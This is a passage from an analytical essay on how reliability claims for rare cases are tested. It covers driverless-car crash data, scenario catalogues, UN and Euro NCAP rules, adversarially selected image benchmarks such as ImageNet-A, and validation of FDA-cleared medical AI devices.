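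Many failures also never appear in the crash statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance does not raise the crash rate unless it hits something. When Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 because of construction zones, the federal data showed no incident in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, according to the same report. Koopman has argued that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, Infobae reports. That is a fair criticism of how a company may use such figures, but they do measure total harm from crashes, which a list of edge cases does not.

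### Who chooses the scenarios

A scenario catalogue can test a rare scene as often as engineers like. To get from its results to a failure rate, they would also need to know how often each scene occurs:

R = Σ pₛfₛ + p₀f₀.

Here pₛ is how often scenario s occurs per mile, and fₛ is how often the car fails in it. The last term covers everything outside the catalogue. Testing measures fₛ, and traffic records may give pₛ, but the catalogue contains no information about f₀.

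Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once every 1,000 miles, and a test catalogue covers 99.9% of these situations. The car then meets one outside the catalogue once every million miles. If it passes every test but fails in half of the situations outside the catalogue, it fails once every 2 million miles. If each failure caused a serious injury, the car's serious-injury rate would be more than twice the human rate in the areas where Waymo operates.

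If a car passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from dangerous situations on the road, the 3/n bound implies that it probably fails in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. The bound does not help when engineers choose the tests, because they may choose situations they already know how to handle.

ISO 21448, the standard under which developers look for edge cases, classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer searches for unknown hazardous scenarios and decides when to stop, so any assessment of how well the catalogue of scenarios covers real driving depends partly on the developer's own judgement.

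Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers in Europe, chooses the tests itself and applies them to every manufacturer. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses in front of the car at a set speed. Using the same tests for every manufacturer makes the results easy to compare and prevents a company from picking only the tests its car will pass. But Euro NCAP publishes the procedures in advance, so manufacturers can design for them. A good result with a standard dummy is also weak evidence that the car will detect a person whose legs are hidden or a lorry on its side.

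The United Nations has moved away from relying on a fixed list of manoeuvres. Its earlier rules for automated lane keeping described specific ones, such as another car cutting in, and used a model of a careful driver to decide which collisions were avoidable. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under them, manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

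One of the two texts, a global technical regulation, requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads; a safety case that covers the whole driving task; and monitoring after the vehicles enter service (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation 185, contains rules for approving vehicles, including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the company's safety management and later monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the technical regulation sets no single performance figure.

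Avoiding a fixed list of test scenarios is sensible for rare scenes, since any list would omit most of them and companies would train for the rest. It also gives the manufacturer more say over which scenarios are enough, and leaves authorities to judge an argument instead of a score. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules establish a shared method of validation. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, was more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director called them the beginning of a framework and not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

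Real crashes are another source of scenarios, and they leave companies less room to choose. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Those results are impressive, but the cases are all crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. Speeding, alcohol and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and software that keeps to the speed limit and can't be impaired by alcohol can avoid some of them without recognising anything unusual. A sample of fatal crashes will rarely include scenes that people handle easily but a machine may not, such as a row of cones across a lane or an overturned lorry in daylight.

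Simulating continuous traffic can produce a crash rate without a fixed list of scenarios. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated episodes with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. But the simulator gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects, so the test covered only planning. To estimate how often a perception system fails, researchers would need simulated camera images in which rare scenes appear about as often as they do on real roads.

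### Tests built from another model's failures

The well-known image benchmark ImageNet-A, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), consists entirely of photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues selected 7,500 of these, covering 200 ImageNet classes. Another standard network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% of them correctly.

The selection removed photographs that a similar network could handle, so DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy does not measure how well it does on unusual photographs in general. It does show that the two networks make many of the same mistakes, which an average score on ordinary pictures would not reveal.

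Selecting one model's failures also makes other models look better by comparison. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of ordinary pictures, and both are wrong on the same 12%. If researchers keep only the 20% that the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second scores 40%, because it is right on 8 of every 20, although the two are equally accurate on the full set.

CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A probably comes partly from how the test pictures were selected. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network that is equally accurate on ImageNet. CLIP led by 72.3% to 32.6% on ObjectNet and by 77.1% to 2.7% on ImageNet-A, nearly twice the margin. Nobody selected ObjectNet's pictures by a model's mistakes, so CLIP's lead there shows that it is clearly more robust. But ImageNet-A contains pictures that a close relative of ResNet-101 got wrong, so it is especially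 hard for ResNet-101.

A driving company's collection of past failures has the same bias. Suppose an old version failed 200 times on a million recorded miles, and a new version handles 160 of those cases. The company could truthfully say it had fixed 80% of known failures. But the new version might also fail in 120 places where the old one did not, and tests on the old failures would miss these. It would then have 160 failures in total, only 20% fewer than the old version.

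### What medical researchers have counted

Medicine is the field where researchers have most often checked how approved AI products were tested. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between 2015 and 2020. The public summaries for 126 of them (97%) described only retrospective tests, which use data collected before the study. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. The summaries for 93 devices did not report testing at more than one site.

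In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). They found retrospective validation for 144 and prospective validation for 148, including 22 tested in randomised trials. This count and the earlier one used different criteria, so the higher share of prospective tests does not prove that practice has improved.

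Neither count shows how often developers picked easy or convenient patients. A retrospective test that included every patient from several hospitals would be a better guide to ordinary performance than a prospective study of a few selected patients. The missing information about sites is more worrying for rare cases, because a single hospital may rarely see some types of patient or use some types of scanner.

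Choosing test cases by diagnosis can also mislead unintentionally. Most alarms for a rare condition can be false, as with detectors of unfamiliar road scenes, but a test set with many patients who have the condition hides this. Suppose a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without one. If half the patients in the test set have a collapsed lung, about 90% of the model's alarms are correct. In a hospital where 1% of patients have one, fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct.

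Even a fair sample can hide a group on which a model does badly. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured this for a model that relied partly on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. They measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.87 overall and 0.94 on patients with a drain, but only 0.77 on those without one, the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

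The researchers could discover this because the images were archived and someone could go back and label the drains. Stored data has this advantage over a failure rate from live use. A driving company with recordings could do the same for overturned lorries if someone thought to look for them and the archive contained enough.

### What can be counted for driving

The closest thing to a count in driving is the share of crashes without usable mileage. Of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, only the 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars had mileage that Teoh and colleagues could use. They could not calculate a crash rate for the other 95 (60%), which involved other companies or Waymo cars with a person supervising. This is a share of crashes, not of claims, but it shows how seldom outsiders can check the most basic kind of reliability claim.

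US law requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving. They also ask for one clear record per crash, limits on how much companies may redact, and standard codes for damage and injuries. Reading every description by hand, as they did, will become impractical as fleets grow. David Harkey, president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

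Even with better mileage data, outsiders would need more information to tell whether a company had hand-picked its other evidence. For a scenario test, the company would have to disclose who chose the scenarios, how many they considered and dropped, and whether any had been used in training. It would also have to report the result of the first attempt, since engineers can keep fixing software until it passes a given set of tests. For a claim about a rare scene on the road, outsiders would need to know how many times the cars met it with a given version of the software and how many times they failed.
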